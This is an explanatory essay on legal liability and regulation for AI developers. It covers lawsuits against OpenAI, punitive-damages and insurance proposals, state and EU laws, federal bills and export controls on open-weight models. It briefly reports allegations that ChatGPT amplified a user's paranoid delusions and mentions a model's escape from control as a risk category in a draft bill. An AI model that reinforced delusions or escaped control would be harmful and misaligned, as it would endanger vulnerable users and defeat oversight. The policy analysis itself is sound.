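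In April, victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. The families allege that several OpenAI employees recommended contacting the police, but the company refused in order to protect its reputation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. They also allege that the attack was a foreseeable result of ChatGPT's design. OpenAI replied that it has a "zero-tolerance policy" for violent uses and has strengthened its safeguards. The families' lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and relatives of a child who dies often cannot recover anything in British Columbia.

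More suits followed on behalf of teachers and students, as Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. British Columbia's government filed its own in September, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the killer's chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

These suits differ from the invented case because they depend so much on what OpenAI knew about one person. In *Tarasoff*'s terms, the families have to persuade a court that a chatbot company can owe a duty like a therapist's, and that the messages showed a real threat to somebody. If the families' account of the messages is right, OpenAI's position resembled that of the shopkeeper whose customer announces an arson. A ruling for the families would have little bearing on a company that had no warning about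 a particular user.

Such a ruling could also discourage companies from monitoring their users, because monitoring produces evidence that lawyers can later use against them. A company that publishes its model's weights can't see how people use the model, so it collects no such evidence and has nobody to report. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring hosted providers to monitor for a few grave dangers and by protecting those that report in good faith.

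Other suits test the design claim. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman say that ChatGPT amplified the "paranoid delusions" of the son who killed her, according to WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide, a court allowed a product-liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling did not establish liability, but it matters because a product-liability claim can succeed without proof that the company was careless.

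### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Damages for the 1,000 deaths in the invented case come to about $10 billion, which the largest AI companies could pay. Damages stop working as a deterrent when the harm is much greater than the company's worth. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it.

Suppose such a firm's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that harm, and a $200 million safeguard would halve the chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But the firm can lose only $100 billion, so the safeguard would save it just $50 million in expected damages, and the firm has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. At Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, damages of $10 million per death would total about 100 times the world's yearly economic output,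 and there might be no working court to award them.

Even after a disaster, a firm may expect to keep some of its assets. Days after the 11 September attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they carried and set up a public fund, which paid victims about $7 billion. Helping the victims quickly was humane, but executives at other firms could reasonably conclude that the government will pay for a large enough disaster.

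The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes charging developers for the catastrophe before it happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken with everyone else. Let p be the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, H its cost, and q the chance of a smaller case that ends in court. The developer pays for the whole risk on average if the punitive award is

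D = p × H ÷ q

A 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $1 billion. The award in a smaller case should then be $10 billion if that case had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, or $100 billion if it had a 1 in 100 chance. An award of $100 billion could bankrupt the developer, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have their own money at risk, which would give them a reason to inspect the model and charge careless companies more.

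American courts would probably resist such awards. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that an award more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. A $10 billion award on top of $50 million in compensation would be 200 times as large. The jury would also have to estimate p, q and H, none of which anyone can measure. And the scheme collects nothing if the catastrophe comes first, so it suits hacking, where small incidents are common, better than engineered pandemics, where the first case to reach a court might be the catastrophe.

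Insurers face the same lack of data. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that besides not knowing the probabilities, nobody can even list the events that might need a price. They draw on an American programme created after 11 September, when insurers had begun to exclude terrorism from their policies. Under it, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, in which one team would write detailed scenarios, underwriters working separately would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. Separating the teams should stop the people who invent a vivid story from also deciding how likely it is. The estimates would still be guesses, but the exercise would make them explicit and easier to criticise.

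Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring a disaster that no company could pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining costs. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the industry set up its own inspection body.

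A similar pool might give the few leading AI companies a reason to inspect one another. But Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $200 billion in 2016, about twelve times the American pool, and critics have long called the cap on liability a subsidy. An AI pool would also be harder to run, because regulators know where every reactor is, while a foreign company could publish dangerous model weights without joining.

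### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Regulation can bind a company that is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, because the duties apply before any harm occurs. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows it closely.

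| Rule | What developers must do | Harm threshold | Maximum penalty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | $1 million per violation | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Publishing weights counts as deployment |
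| EU AI Act | For the most capable models: test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | No number of deaths; the law presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| White House accord | Keep internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | None | No separate rule |

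Neither state forbids the release of a dangerous model. A developer that describes a risk honestly, follows its own framework and publishes the weights anyway has broken neither law. Both laws also exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is a version of the marginal-risk test, but it compares the model only with non-AI sources, so a developer can't excuse its release by pointing to a competitor's.

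The state penalties are small. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was going through, according to its own analysis. New York made similar cuts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, while the European maximum would be $600 million. The published frameworks may matter more than the fines. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the families in the invented case could show the jury what the developer had promised in its framework and what it did.

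The White House accord has no legal force, though a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Some legislators would rather reward developers for good conduct than punish them for bad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this approach the "carrot" and describes it as immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. An early version of California's SB 813 might have protected developers whose models a private body had certified, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026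 does not give them this protection. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will approve independent auditors, but developers do not have to hire one. In a suit over harm, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

That is a sensible compromise. A careful audit gives the developer some protection, but the families can still argue that the auditor missed an obvious danger. Full immunity would have removed the developer's reason to do more than the auditor asked, and the developer may be paying the auditor.

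### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*), but several members want to make it easier to sue AI developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would allow claims for negligence and for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. It would also treat a business that substantially modifies a system as its developer (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The victims of an attack are nearly always third parties, since they never agreed to the developer's terms or used its product.

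Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose civil and criminal liability for developers who fail to install reasonable safeguards when they know, or should know, that an AI agent can hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy as saying that heads of big AI companies could "face prison time". The threat of prison would deter an executive even when the possible damages exceed everything the company owns. But juries would have to decide what counts as reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, and the threat might also discourage companies from testing for abilities they would rather not know about.

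Other drafts would let the government stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one under negotiation in the Senate would also impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. Under a draft circulated by Anthropic and described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the same threshold as in California and New York. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

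A power to block a release matters most for open weights, because an order issued after publication is nearly useless. But the requirement to show a near-term risk could be hard to meet for these models if the danger lies in what strangers will do with their copies in two years. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules, so it could leave the public with less protection if judges read the federal test narrowly.

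### Export controls after publication

Governments can restrict a hosted model almost at once. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable and Mythos models for everyone because an order required a licence to give foreigners access, and the company could not check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Such an order would not work on published weights, and American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

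The US government has tried to control published software before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages, and copies soon reached other countries. Officials investigated him for three years over a possible breach of export rules, then dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. By 2000 the government had largely given up restricting such software.

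Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are things that nobody can download, such as advanced chips and time on large computers, because running or altering a large model takes a lot of computing power. A government can restrict chip sales, or require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers. It can also control weights that are still private, including those of the next model. Chip controls may slow a foreign developer that would otherwise publish a more dangerous model next year.

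These measures are much less effective against small actors. A dozen people can rent computers by the hour under a false name, or use a smaller model that runs on ordinary equipment. Export rules have little effect on an attacker who lives in the country that imposes them. Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power would reach some of these people, but only while dangerous models remain too big to run at home.
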